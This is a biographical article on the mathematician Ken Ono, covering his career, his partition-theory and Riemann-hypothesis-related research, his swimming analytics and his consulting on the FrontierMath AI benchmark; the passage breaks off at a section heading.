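# Ken Ono: number theorist, public advocate for mathematics and founding mathematician at Axiom Math

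## Education, university posts and public work

Ken Ono, born in Philadelphia in 1968, is an American number theorist, a mathematician who studies whole numbers and the patterns among them. Much of his research starts from formulas left by the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He was a professor at four American universities and took leave from the last, the University of Virginia, to become founding mathematician at the AI company Axiom Math in December 2025.

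Many of Ono's best-known results concern partitions. A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring the order, so that 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 count once. The number 4 has five of them:

- 4
- 3 + 1
- 2 + 2
- 2 + 1 + 1
- 1 + 1 + 1 + 1

Mathematicians write p(n) for the number of partitions of n. This number grows quickly with n, from p(4) = 5 to p(6) = 11 and p(29) = 4,565.

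Ramanujan (1887–1920) came from a family of modest means in southern India. He dropped out of college twice, largely taught himself mathematics, and worked as a clerk while filling notebooks with formulas, mostly without proofs. He sent pages of results to G. H. Hardy, a number theorist at Cambridge, who replied in 1913. Ono explained in Phi Beta Kappa's *Math Professor Ken Ono Is Connecting Swimming, Ramanujan, and Hollywood* that some of the results were false and some were already known, but others were so strange that Hardy decided nobody could have faked them. Hardy brought Ramanujan to England, where they worked together for about five years. Ramanujan died at 32. When Ono retells the story, he usually dwells on Ramanujan's failure at college and on the stranger who bothered to read his letter, and both have shaped Ono's work outside research.

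### From high school dropout to doctorate

Ono's father, Takashi Ono, was a number theorist at Johns Hopkins University and expected his youngest son to become one too. Julian Stanley, a Johns Hopkins psychologist who studied mathematically gifted children, followed Ono from an early age. By high school Ono hated mathematics, which meant little to him beyond test scores.

In April 1984 Ono's father, Takashi, received a letter from Janaki Ammal, Ramanujan's widow, thanking him for helping to pay for a bust of her husband. Ken, then sixteen, heard Ramanujan's story for the first time and noticed that his father's hero was a college dropout. He told Bonato in *Interview with a mathematician* that he used this to argue with his parents for leaving school, and that to his surprise it worked. He left Towson High School in Maryland without a diploma and went to live with a brother in Montreal.

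The University of Chicago had a route for applicants who had not finished high school, and Stanley wrote Ono a recommendation. Ono told Saikia in *In Conversation with Prof. Ken Ono* that he meant to study medicine until organic chemistry ended that plan. For three years he did as little work as he could, and his grade average was about 2.7 out of 4. In 1988, a television documentary about Ramanujan and a graduate analysis course taught by the Chicago mathematician Paul Sally changed his mind. Sally offered to telephone graduate schools on Ono's behalf if Ono promised to give mathematics a real try. Ono took his BA in 1989 and went to the University of California, Los Angeles.

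He did not do well there at first. University of Chicago Magazine's *Infinite possibilities* reports that he almost failed his first attempt at the qualifying exam in algebra, while Ono says in Scientific American's *Inspired by Genius* that he failed it. Then he met Basil Gordon, who took him on as his last doctoral student. Gordon spent months talking to him about music and poetry before they did any mathematics, according to Bhāvanā's *Truth via Beauty*, and read Robert Kanigel's new biography of Ramanujan, *The Man Who Knew Infinity*, with him. He also steered Ono towards modular forms, highly symmetric functions with roots in Ramanujan's work. Ono finished his PhD in 1993.

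### Posts and offices

After short appointments in Georgia and Illinois, Ono spent two years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where his father had worked in the 1950s. He has said that he stopped needing other people's recognition during this time. The posts below follow his CV. Some dates overlap because one appointment began before the previous one had formally ended.

| Years | Institution | Post |
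|---|---|---|
| 1995–97 | Institute for Advanced Study | Member (a visiting researcher) |
| 1997–2000 | Penn State | Assistant professor, then Martarano Professor |
| 1999–2011 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Associate professor, professor, then Manasse Professor and Hilldale Professor |
| 2010–20 | Emory University | Asa Griggs Candler Professor |
| 2019– | University of Virginia | Thomas Jefferson Professor to 2022, then Marvin Rosenblum Professor; now on leave |

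At Virginia, he chaired the mathematics department from August 2021 to January 2023 and was STEM Advisor to the Provost, the university's chief academic officer, from October 2022 to January 2026. As advisor, he worked on how the university taught, ran and funded science and engineering, and on public engagement with those fields. Over roughly the same period, he hosted *Hoos in STEM*, a podcast about the university's research.

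Ono was a vice president of the American Mathematical Society, the main society of American research mathematicians, from 2018 to 2021, and chaired the mathematics section of the American Association for the Advancement of Science from 2020 to 2023. His CV describes both roles in general terms, as leading efforts to put mathematics and science at the service of society. From 2010 to 2022 he sat on the U.S. National Committee for Mathematics, a ten-member body that handles cooperation with the International Mathematical Union, and he was an American delegate to the union's 2018 General Assembly. Since March 2025 he has served on the Mathematical Sciences Education Board of the National Academies, which gives national guidance on mathematics research and education. He also edits journals and is editor-in-chief of three, including *The Ramanujan Journal*.

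Ono's other public work is advising government, chiefly on security. From 2022 to 2025 he sat on the advisory board of the National Security Agency, the American agency for electronic intelligence and codes, and advised its director on computational and mathematical questions. The agency had already given him a young investigator award in 1997 and later helped pay for his summer programmes for students.

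### Honours

Most of the prizes that mark stages in Ono's career came early and close together. In 1999 he received a Sloan Research Fellowship, worth $35,000, and a Packard Fellowship, worth $625,000. Both go to promising researchers near the start of a faculty career. *University of Chicago Magazine* traces both awards to the theorem on partitions that he proved while at Penn State. In 2000 President Bill Clinton gave him a Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), worth $500,000, which is the US government's highest honour for researchers early in their careers.

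Ono received a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2003, which gives people with an established record time for a project of their own. In 2005 the National Science Foundation named him a Distinguished Teaching Scholar, a $305,000 award for active researchers who also do notable work in undergraduate education. The American Mathematical Society made him a Fellow in 2012, a distinction for contributions to creating, explaining or applying mathematics. His CV also lists a Silver Effie, an advertising award, for a Super Bowl beer commercial in which he appeared.

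### Students

Ono's CV lists 34 PhD students, 17 postdoctoral researchers and more than 300 students who came through his Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REUs). He has run these summer programmes since 1998. Participants work on original problems, which mathematics students used to start doing only in graduate school. The grants he lists for the REUs since 2009 total about $1.9 million from the NSF and $480,000 from the National Security Agency.

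Ten of these undergraduates won the Morgan Prize, which honours research by an undergraduate in North America. The prize began in 1995 and has a single winner in most years, so ten is a remarkable number for one mentor. The CV also lists nine Schafer Prizes, which are for undergraduate women in mathematics. Two former students later won Mirzakhani New Frontiers Prizes, which go to women who have recently finished a doctorate. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Ono, because a well-known programme can pick from very strong applicants, some of whom would have done well anywhere. Still, it takes skill to choose problems that an undergraduate can finish in a summer and whose solutions experts find worth reading. One of his research students, Carina Hong, later founded Axiom Math.

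Ono plays down grades and test scores, which is consistent with his own history. In the Phi Beta Kappa interview, he described opening a course at Virginia by asking who knows the Pythagorean theorem. Every hand goes up, but when he asks for a proof, perhaps two or three students in a class of thirty can give one. His point is that reciting the formula is different from knowing it.

### The film, the memoir and the talent search

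Ono came to film-making by accident in June 2014, when Matthew Brown, who was writing and directing a film of Kanigel's biography, emailed him for help with props. Brown wanted to know what should be on the blackboards and which formulas belonged in the notebooks. A call with the art department, planned for fifteen minutes, lasted three hours, Ono told Bonato, and within days he was at Pinewood Studios near London.

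There he corrected the mathematics on screen, worked on the script and sat in on rehearsals with Dev Patel, who played Ramanujan, and Jeremy Irons, who played Hardy. Irons told him that he found mathematics boring and needed help to sound like a professor. In one scene they rehearsed, Ramanujan and Hardy look for a formula that estimates the partition numbers p(n). By Ono's account, Patel learned that these numbers grow very fast and that the formula is nearly right, but the schedule left little time for more. An artist in the art department learned to imitate Ramanujan's handwriting and made ten copies of his first letter to Hardy. *The Man Who Knew Infinity* came out in 2015 with Ono as mathematical consultant and associate producer, though some later profiles list him as a producer.

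Amir Aczel, a writer of popular mathematics books, proposed Ono's memoir, *My Search for Ramanujan* (2016), after covering one of Ono's theorems for *Discover* magazine in 2014 and learning how he had got into mathematics. Ono at first refused, but he told *Bhāvanā* that he changed his mind because the book might help students in trouble. Aczel died when it was nearly done. The memoir sets Ramanujan's life beside Ono's and is frank about failure. "I wrote this book to show off my weaknesses," Ono told *Scientific American*. In the same interview, he attacked the belief that people are either born good at mathematics or not.

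Ono and the companies behind the film launched the Spirit of Ramanujan initiative in 2016 to find gifted people who lack money, teachers or a university, and to give each of them funds and, where possible, a mentor. In the first round, according to *University of Chicago Magazine*, anyone could take an online quiz in mathematics and logic, and high scorers then filled out an application. The initiative received more than 8,000 applications. The first four winners included Ishwar Karthik, a boy in Qatar who had worked out his own method for computing digits of π at age ten. The initiative paired him with a number theorist at a nearby campus, and the two met weekly.

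Ono found another winner, Martin Irungu, without a quiz. After Ono lectured at the University of Nairobi, Irungu stood up in an audience of 500 and offered a correction, drawing on a proof from the 1930s. Ono took him for an advanced graduate student, but Irungu had just left high school. He could not afford the university's fees and had been reading in its library. Ono got him a visa within 48 hours and brought him to Emory for a week.

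Irungu's case shows a difficulty with the scheme. Ono has said that he wants creativity and has no interest in people who merely score well, since they are already easy to find. Yet applicants reach the next stage by scoring well on a quiz, which selects for something close to what he wants to avoid, though it is not obvious what else would work with thousands of applicants. The search has since widened from mathematics to science and engineering. Ono's homepage in 2026 gives a total of 125 awards in 23 countries, but this does not show how many recipients became the outliers he was looking for.

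### Measuring swimmers

Ono's work with swimmers also began with a student. Andrew Wilson, who had joined Emory's swim team without being recruited, took Ono's number theory course in the autumn of 2014, and the two wondered whether mathematics could make him faster. Kamran's University of Virginia profile also mentions a trip to Oslo, where Norwegian mathematicians told Ono how they helped their country's skiers. Ono recalled in Quanta Magazine's *How America’s Fastest Swimmers Use Math to Win Gold* (2024) that the first equipment was accelerometers designed for tracking sharks, which he bought and fastened around swimmers' waists with plastic kitchen wrap. By January 2018 Emory had a formal study. Emory University's *A stroke of genius* (2018) described its aim as building a precise model of peak performance in each of the four strokes, which coaches could use to assess individual swimmers.

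Ono and four co-authors, including the Olympic swimmer Kate Douglass, give the fullest account of the method in *Swimming in Data* (Douglass, Lamb and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes two kinds of sensor. One is worn on the wrist, ankle or back and records acceleration in three directions 512 times a second, compared with 24 frames a second for ordinary video. The other is a band on the hand that measures differences in water pressure, which the researchers use to work out how hard the hand is pushing and in which direction.

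Raw acceleration data is full of noise, so the first step is to draw a smooth curve f through the measured points (xᵢ, yᵢ). The researchers choose the curve that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The first term is large when the curve is far from the data, and the second is large when the curve wiggles. The number λ sets the balance between them. When λ = 0, the curve passes through every point, including the noise, and a larger λ makes the curve smoother. The team chose λ by trial.

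Newton's second law then does most of the work. A swimmer's mass stays the same during a race, so acceleration shows the net force on the body at each instant: thrust from the limbs, minus drag from the water. Drag follows the formula

F = ½ρv²CA

where ρ is the density of water, v the swimmer's speed, A the area the body presents to the water, and C a coefficient that depends on its shape. A badly held head raises both A and C. Because acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, adding it up over time gives the velocity, and from that the researchers can estimate how much time a swimmer would save by removing a given source of drag. They call the resulting model of an athlete a "digital twin", and use it to try out changes in kicks, breathing and timing before anyone gets wet. They have built more than a hundred.

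Douglass is the best documented case. When Ono's group tested her in November 2020, she did not race the 200-metre breaststroke, and her best time, from before college, was 2 minutes 30.4 seconds. The data showed that she lost speed in the underwater glide after the dive and after each turn because she held her head out of line with her body. The group predicted that fixing this would save 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per glide, or 0.4 to 0.6 seconds over the four glides in the race. After three years of practice, a new test in October 2023 put the saving at 0.11 seconds per glide, or 0.44 seconds in all. About twelve weeks later she swam 2:19.30, breaking the American record by 0.29 seconds. She won the event at the Paris Olympics on 1 August 2024.

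These numbers support a modest claim quite well, because the prediction came first and the measured saving fell within its range, towards the low end. By the paper's figures, the better glide also saved more time than the margin of the record. But Douglass had improved by about eleven seconds, and the glide accounts for roughly 4 per cent of that. The rest came from training, coaching, growing stronger and any other changes the tests suggested, and nobody can separate their effects.

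The hand sensors gave a quicker result with Paige Madden, a freestyle swimmer. In April 2024 Ono's team calculated how much of the force from her right hand pointed in the direction she wanted to go. On the first lap it was 59.1 per cent, close to the highest they had ever seen. By lap eight it had dropped to 42.1 per cent, as she tired and her stroke deteriorated. They gave her some cues, and the next day the lap-eight figure was close to 50 per cent. A month later she swam a personal best. One swimmer on two consecutive days is weak evidence, and an athlete may well swim more carefully the day after hearing what is wrong. Ono told *Quanta Magazine* that the same sensors have never worked for breaststroke, where he gets data but cannot make sense of it.

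The team results are even harder to interpret. Virginia's women won their first national championship in 2020–21, the season Ono began advising them, and had not lost the title when the paper appeared. According to Scientific American's *‘Digital Twins’ Give Olympic Swimmers a Boost* (2024), nine swimmers with digital twins went to the Paris Games. Over the same years, though, Virginia was coached by Todd DeSorbo, the head coach of the US women's Olympic team, and it attracted swimmers who were already very fast. Claire Curzan, for example, had won the U.S. Open before she transferred there from Stanford. Douglass and colleagues do not compare the swimmers with similar athletes who trained without sensors, and they stress that swimmers and coaches do the hard part. Wilson won a gold medal at the Tokyo Games by swimming the breaststroke leg of the medley relay in the preliminaries.

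"We haven't discovered or invented any new math," Ono told *Quanta Magazine*. He attributed the results to Newton's laws, some linear algebra and close attention to detail. He values that people outside his field can see the point of the work, which he said had rarely happened to him in pure mathematics.

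## His mathematics: partitions, modular forms and Ramanujan

Most of Ono's research on partitions rests on a device that Leonhard Euler introduced in the eighteenth century. Euler put all the partition numbers into one infinite series, with p(n) as the coefficient of qⁿ, and found that the series equals a simple product:

p(0) + p(1)q + p(2)q² + … = 1/(1 − q) × 1/(1 − q²) × 1/(1 − q³) × …

By convention p(0) = 1. The two sides agree because each way of choosing one term from every factor on the right corresponds to a partition. The first factor is 1 + q + q² + …, and the term chosen from it determines how many 1s the partition contains. The factor 1/(1 − q²) = 1 + q² + q⁴ + … does the same for 2s, and so on. Exactly five choices have exponents that add up to 4, one for each partition of 4.

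So far q is only a label. Things change when q becomes a complex number, q = e^(2πiz), with z in the upper half of the complex plane. Apart from a factor of q^(1/24), Euler's product is then the reciprocal of Dedekind's eta function:

η(z) = q^(1/24) (1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)…

Eta has symmetries that nobody would guess from counting partitions. Replacing z by z + 1 only multiplies it by a constant, and replacing z by −1/z multiplies it by √(−iz). A modular form is a function with symmetries of this kind. In the simplest case,

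f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)ᵏ f(z)

for all whole numbers a, b, c and d with ad − bc = 1, where k is the "weight" of the form. Eta has weight 1/2, so the partition series has weight −1/2.

Modular forms are useful because the well-behaved ones of a given weight and type form a finite-dimensional space. If enough of the first coefficients of two forms in that space match, all their coefficients match, so a finite calculation can prove infinitely many facts. The partition series does not belong to such a space, because it blows up at the edge of the half-plane. Ono's best-known theorem on partitions depends on a way around this obstacle.

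### Congruences

Ramanujan proved that, for every n from 0 up:

- 5 divides p(5n + 4)
- 7 divides p(7n + 5)
- 11 divides p(11n + 6)

The rule for 5 covers p(4) = 5, p(9) = 30 and p(14) = 135. Ramanujan also had an identity that makes it obvious, which Bringmann, Craig and Ono (2025), in *Ramanujan’s partition generating functions modulo ℓ*, took as a model for other primes:

p(4) + p(9)q + p(14)q² + … = 5 × [(1 − q⁵)(1 − q¹⁰)…]⁵ / [(1 − q)(1 − q²)…]⁶

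Everything after the 5 expands into a series with whole-number coefficients, 1 + 6q + 27q² + …, so the coefficients on the left are 5 × 1, 5 × 6, 5 × 27 and so on.

Ramanujan thought there were "no equally simple properties for any moduli involving primes other than these three". In the 1960s A. O. L. Atkin and J. N. O'Brien found some less simple ones, such as that 13 always divides p(17,303n + 237). Mathematicians disagreed about whether there were many more. Ono, in *Distribution of the partition function modulo m*, settled the matter in 2000 by proving that such congruences exist for every prime modulus from 5 up. One of his examples is that 13 divides

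p(157,525,693n + 111,247)

for every n. The smallest number this covers, p(111,247), has more than 360 digits, so it is no surprise that nobody had spotted the pattern in a table.

Ono's proof avoids the infinite-dimensional problem by working only with remainders modulo a prime m. It uses a new series whose nth coefficient, a(n), is p((mn + 1)/24) when (mn + 1)/24 is a whole number and 0 otherwise. Because (1 − X)ᵐ and 1 − Xᵐ have the same coefficients modulo m, Ono could show that this series agrees, modulo m, with a modular form from a finite-dimensional space. The form's weight is (m² − m − 1)/2, which is half of an odd number.

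Two older results then apply. Goro Shimura had found a way to turn forms of half-integral weight into forms of whole-number weight. His method is compatible with the Hecke operators, which are standard ways of recombining a form's coefficients, one for each prime ℓ. Jean-Pierre Serre had proved that for a positive proportion of primes ℓ, the Hecke operator makes every coefficient of every form in the whole-number-weight space divisible by m. For Ono's series, this means that m divides

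a(ℓ²n) + A·a(n) + B·a(n/ℓ²)

where A and B are numbers that depend on ℓ and n. A is zero whenever ℓ divides n, and a(n/ℓ²) counts as zero unless ℓ² divides n. So take n = ℓN, where ℓ does not divide N. Two of the three terms vanish, leaving only a(ℓ³N), which m must therefore divide. That is a congruence for partition numbers. For m = 13, Ono checked with a finite computation that ℓ = 59 works, and his example follows.

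The theorem also proved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that every prime divides at least one partition number. It is much more useful for proving that congruences exist than for finding them, but an algorithm by R. L. Weaver produced 76,065 of them in 2001, and by 2012 F. Johansson had extended the list to more than 22 billion. Ono and Scott Ahlgren generalized the theorem to every modulus not divisible by 2 or 3. About ten years after the original theorem, Ono wrote that there do not seem to be any such congruences for 2 and 3. Of the first 10,000 partition numbers, 4,996 are even and 5,004 are odd, close to the split expected by chance.

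Ono traced the idea to an unpublished manuscript of Ramanujan's that contains two families of congruences modulo 13. One family includes p(6) = 11, whose index is (13 × 11 + 1)/24. Replacing the 13 in that index with 13³ gives the next number, p(1,007). Each further step multiplies the power of 13 by another 13², and each remainder on division by 13 is six times the previous one, reduced modulo 13, so the remainders run 11, 1, 6, 10 and so on. Ono proved that cycles of this sort occur for every prime from 5 up. In *ℓ-adic properties of the partition function*, Folsom, Kent and Ono extended the study from primes to their powers and called the resulting behaviour "fractal" because similar patterns recur at each higher power.

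### Mock theta functions

In January 1920, about three months before he died, Ramanujan wrote to Hardy about 17 new functions that he called mock theta functions. One of them begins

f(q) = 1 + q/(1 + q)² + q⁴/((1 + q)²(1 + q²)²) + …

Mock theta functions behave almost exactly like modular forms near the points where a modular form would blow up, but they lack the symmetries of modular forms. Ramanujan gave examples but no general theory, and for eighty years nobody could satisfactorily explain what the functions were.

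In his 2002 doctoral thesis, Sander Zwegers showed how to obtain the missing symmetries. He added a specific correction term, which is not differentiable in the complex sense, to each mock theta function. A mock theta function is therefore one piece of a larger symmetrical object, now called a harmonic Maass form.

Ono and Kathrin Bringmann, a number theorist now at the University of Cologne, applied this to partitions. The physicist Freeman Dyson had defined the rank of a partition as its largest part minus the number of parts. The five partitions of 4 have ranks 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3, which leave five different remainders on division by 5. Dyson conjectured that grouping the partitions of 5n + 4 by these remainders always gives five groups of equal size, which would explain why 5 divides p(5n + 4). Atkin and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer later proved the conjecture.

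Rank also appears in Ramanujan's f(q), where the coefficient of qⁿ is the number of partitions of n with even rank minus the number with odd rank. For n = 4, this is 1 − 4 = −3. George Andrews, building on work by Leila Dragonette, had conjectured an exact formula for these coefficients, and Bringmann and Ono proved it in 2006. They then showed that a family of series that sort partitions by rank also comes from harmonic Maass forms, and deduced congruences for ranks like those for p(n). Don Zagier lectured on Zwegers's advance and theirs at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, where mathematicians explain important recent work by others.

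Miranda Cheng, John Duncan and Jeffrey Harvey later conjectured that in 23 cases, known as "umbral moonshine", the coefficients of functions like Ramanujan's describe how certain finite groups of symmetries act on infinite families of vector spaces. Terry Gannon proved one case, and in 2015 Duncan, Michael Griffin and Ono proved the other 22.

### A finite formula for p(n)

Harmonic Maass forms also led to a new formula for p(n) itself. The old one is the formula that Ramanujan and Hardy look for in the film:

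p(n) ≈ e^(π√(2n/3)) / (4n√3)

Hardy and Ramanujan's approximate formula for p(n), the number of partitions of n, gives about 199 million for n = 100, while the true value is 190,569,292. Hans Rademacher later refined their method and obtained an infinite series that adds up to exactly p(n). Adding enough terms and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the exact value. For n = 100, the first term alone is within 350 of it.

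Bruinier and Ono (2011), in *Algebraic formulas for the coefficients of half-integral weight harmonic weak Maass forms*, found a finite sum instead:

p(n) = [P(α₁) + P(α₂) + … + P(αₕ)] / (24n − 1)

Here P is one fixed function, which they constructed from eta and a related series. The points α come from quadratic expressions ax² + bxy + cy² with whole-number coefficients and b² − 4ac = 1 − 24n, where a is a positive multiple of 6 and b leaves remainder 1 on division by 12. Certain changes of variable group these infinitely many expressions into finitely many classes. The formula uses one expression from each class, and for each one, α is the solution of ax² + bx + c = 0 in the upper half-plane.

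For n = 1 there are three classes, with b² − 4ac = −23:

| Quadratic expression | α | P(α), approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 6x² + xy + y² | (−1 + √−23)/12 | 13.965486 |
| 12x² + 13xy + 4y² | (−13 + √−23)/24 | 4.517257 − 3.097891i |
| 18x² + 25xy + 9y² | (−25 + √−23)/36 | 4.517257 + 3.097891i |

The imaginary parts cancel and the total is 23. Dividing by 24 × 1 − 1 = 23 gives p(1) = 1. Bruinier and Ono call this calculation an "amusing" proof.

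Publicity in 2011 oversold this formula as the long-sought way to calculate partition numbers. The sum has finitely many terms, but each P(α) is a complicated number that a computer has to approximate from an infinite series, and the number of terms grows with n. Rademacher's series, developed from Hardy and Ramanujan's formula, remains the practical way to compute p(n).

What the new formula adds is structure. Each P(α) is an algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. For n = 1 the three values are the roots of

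x³ − 23x² + (3592/23)x − 419

and the 23 in front of x² is 23 × p(1). The same happens for every n, so the partition numbers, which come from simple addition, turn up inside polynomials from the classical theory of quadratic expressions. Bruinier and Ono also conjectured that multiplying P(α) by 24n − 1 always gives an algebraic integer, a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. A proof followed within months in *Integrality Properties of the CM-values of Certain Weak Maass Forms* (2011).

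### Jensen polynomials and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s where the sum does not converge. The values of s where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2.

In 1927 George Pólya, working from notes by Johan Jensen, turned this into a question about polynomials. He began with a modified zeta function that has just the zeros in question, and expanded it as a power series around s = 1/2. The coefficients give a sequence of positive numbers γ(0), γ(1), γ(2) and so on. The Jensen polynomial of degree d and shift n uses d + 1 of them in a row, weighted by binomial coefficients. For degree 2 it is

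γ(n) + 2γ(n + 1)X + γ(n + 2)X²

whose roots are real exactly when γ(n + 1)² is at least γ(n)γ(n + 2). Pólya proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every Jensen polynomial, of every degree and shift, has only real roots. In fact it is enough to check the ones with shift 0.

Griffin, Ono, Larry Rolen and Zagier proved in *Jensen polynomials for the Riemann zeta function and other sequences* (2019) that for each degree, all but finitely many shifts give Jensen polynomials with only real roots. They showed that as the shift grows, the Jensen polynomials of a given degree, suitably rescaled, approach a Hermite polynomial. In their version, the Hermite polynomial of degree 2 is X² − 2, with roots ±√2, and the one of degree 3 is X³ − 6X, with roots 0 and ±√6. The roots of a Hermite polynomial are always real and distinct. Non-real roots of a real polynomial come in pairs, so two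 real roots would have to meet before they could leave the real line, and a small enough change to a Hermite polynomial cannot make its roots meet.

The argument works for many other sequences, including the partition numbers, where it proved a conjecture of William Chen, Dennis Jia and Larry Wang. For degree 2, the roots are real from n = 25 on, but not at n = 24, because p(25)² = 1,958² = 3,833,764 is less than p(24) × p(26) = 1,575 × 2,436 = 3,836,700.

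The theorem left finitely many shifts unproved in each degree. This is still a large gap for the Riemann hypothesis, because there are infinitely many degrees and the theorem covers only large shifts, while proving the shift 0 case in every degree would be enough to prove the hypothesis. Griffin and colleagues also proved that every shift works for degrees up to 8, an apparent advance on earlier work that had reached degree 3. However, in a follow-up, *Jensen Polynomials for the Riemann Xi-Function*, Griffin, Ono and colleagues (2019) credited M. Chasse with an earlier proof for all degrees up to 2 × 10¹⁷. Chasse's method relies on computer checks of the zeta function's zeros. If the zeros are in the right place up to height T, the Jensen polynomials have the required property up to degree about T². By October 2026, the range for shift 0 had reached degree 9 × 10²⁴, according to Ono (2026)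 in *An asymptotic Jensen-Pólya criterion for GRH*.

Farmer (2020), in *Jensen polynomials are not a viable route to proving the Riemann Hypothesis*, argued that the 2019 theorem does not bring a proof of the hypothesis closer. Raising the shift amounts to differentiating the function, and for a wide class of functions, repeated differentiation moves the zeros onto the real line wherever they started. The theorem would therefore also hold for functions that fail their own version of the Riemann hypothesis.

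Shift 0 does not have that problem, but Farmer showed that it is a very weak test for non-real zeros. He took the cosine function, whose zeros are all real, and moved the four nearest to ±10 off the real line, to ±10 ± i. The altered function breaks its "Riemann hypothesis" almost at once, since only two positive zeros come before the non-real ones. Yet its Jensen polynomials have only real roots up to degree 118. Its Taylor polynomials, which cut the power series short, show the failure from degree 20.

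Ono and his co-authors did not really dispute this. In the follow-up, Griffin and colleagues called Farmer's interpretation of the Hermite pattern interesting and agreed that Jensen polynomials are "quite inefficient at detecting zeros" in the wrong place. They thought it highly unlikely that partial results on the polynomials would yield any information about the zeros. Farmer was surprised that Hermite polynomials appeared and thought this might be a new universal law. The 2019 theorem is a good result about how a large class of sequences behaves, but both sides' comments suggest it was never much of a step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

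On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that it is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof itself. By Pólya's equivalence, every Jensen polynomial of the zeta function therefore has only real roots, which settles all the cases that Ono and his co-authors had left open.

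### A partition test for primes

Primes are about multiplication and partitions are about addition, so there is no obvious reason for one to know anything about the other. Craig, van Ittersum and Ono (2024), in *Integer partitions detect the primes*, found equations in partition functions whose solutions are exactly the primes. The simplest is that a whole number n ≥ 2 is prime if and only if

(n² − 3n + 2)M₁(n) − 8M₂(n) = 0

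M₁ and M₂ go back to Percy MacMahon, who wanted to use partitions to generalise the sum of a number's divisors (Allen and Craig, 2026, *Quasimodular Forms, Partitions, and Primes in Intervals*). M₁(n) is the total number of parts in all partitions of n that use only one size of part. For M₂(n), each partition of n that uses exactly two sizes contributes the number of parts of one size multiplied by the number of the other, and M₂(n) is the sum of these products.

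For n = 3, the partitions with one size are 3 and 1 + 1 + 1, so M₁(3) = 1 + 3 = 4. The only partition with two sizes is 2 + 1, so M₂(3) = 1. The test gives 2 × 4 − 8 × 1 = 0, as it should for a prime.

For n = 4, the partitions 4, 2 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 give M₁(4) = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The other two, 3 + 1 and 2 + 1 + 1, give M₂(4) = 1 + 2 = 3. The test gives 6 × 7 − 8 × 3 = 42 − 24 = 18, so 4 is not prime.

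This particular equation has a short explanation. M₁(n) is simply the sum of the divisors of n, and a known identity expresses 8M₂(n) as the sum of their cubes minus (2n − 1) times the sum of the divisors. Substituting both into the test turns it into a sum over the divisors d of n:

d(n² − n + 1 − d²)

The divisors 1 and n contribute n² − n and −(n² − n), which cancel. Any divisor in between contributes a positive amount, so the total is zero exactly when n has no other divisors. For n = 4, the only other divisor is 2, which contributes 2 × (16 − 4 + 1 − 4) = 18.

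The same calculation shows why the test is of no use for finding primes. Anyone who computes M₁ and M₂ from divisors has already found out whether n is prime, and listing partitions takes far longer than trying divisors one by one. Standard primality tests handle numbers with thousands of digits. The equation is interesting because it links partitions to primes and is one of infinitely many that do, as Craig and colleagues proved using generalised versions of MacMahon's functions. *The Algebra of Parity-Twisted Crank Moments and a Prime-Detecting Expression* (2026) adds another based on the crank, a relative of Dyson's rank that also accounts for Ramanujan's congruence modulo 11.

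## From testing AI on research problems to joining a start-up

Until the spring of 2025, Ono doubted that AI would be much use in mathematical research. He used to begin talks by introducing himself as "NI", for naturally intelligent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* feature quoted in SwimSwam's *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia*. He thought chatbots were good at problems similar to those they had been trained on and poor at anything that needed a new idea. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that early versions of ChatGPT would give 9.11 as larger than 9.8.

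Ono used AI despite his doubts. ChatGPT found papers that he had missed, and in Epoch AI's filmed interview *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, he said that computers had supplied the first hints of the partition equations that detect primes. The interviewer had asked about AI, but Ono did not say what sort of program had found the pattern.

By then he was also a freelance mathematical consultant for Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. He changed his mind while working on its hardest mathematics test, FrontierMath.

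### How FrontierMath works

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, commissioned the first 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them, as Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Mathematicians write the problems and keep them unpublished so that models cannot have learned the answers. Each problem needs an answer that a computer can check, such as an exact whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. Epoch AI wants a guess to have less than a 1 per cent chance of being right, which rules out yes-or-no questions. Other mathematicians then check each problem for errors and ambiguity and rate its difficulty.

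Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current version, in which a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the argument is not graded. This makes scoring quick and objective, but a model can get the point by relying on a pattern that a mathematician would have to prove.

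The scores are also easy to over-interpret. When OpenAI's o3 model reached 25 per cent, Elliot Glazer, who leads the project, expected it to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that he told its author so. The author had also been alarmed by the score, but later decided that they had both overreacted.

The first three tiers of problems range from undergraduate to research level, and by April 2025 a newer OpenAI model, o4-mini, could solve about 20 per cent of them. Epoch AI then set out to collect a fourth tier of 50 problems that would be hard even for specialists. Contributors signed a non-disclosure agreement and discussed their problems only on the messaging app Signal, in case email ended up in a model's training data. They earned $7,500 for each of their problems that o4-mini failed to solve.

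### The weekend in Berkeley

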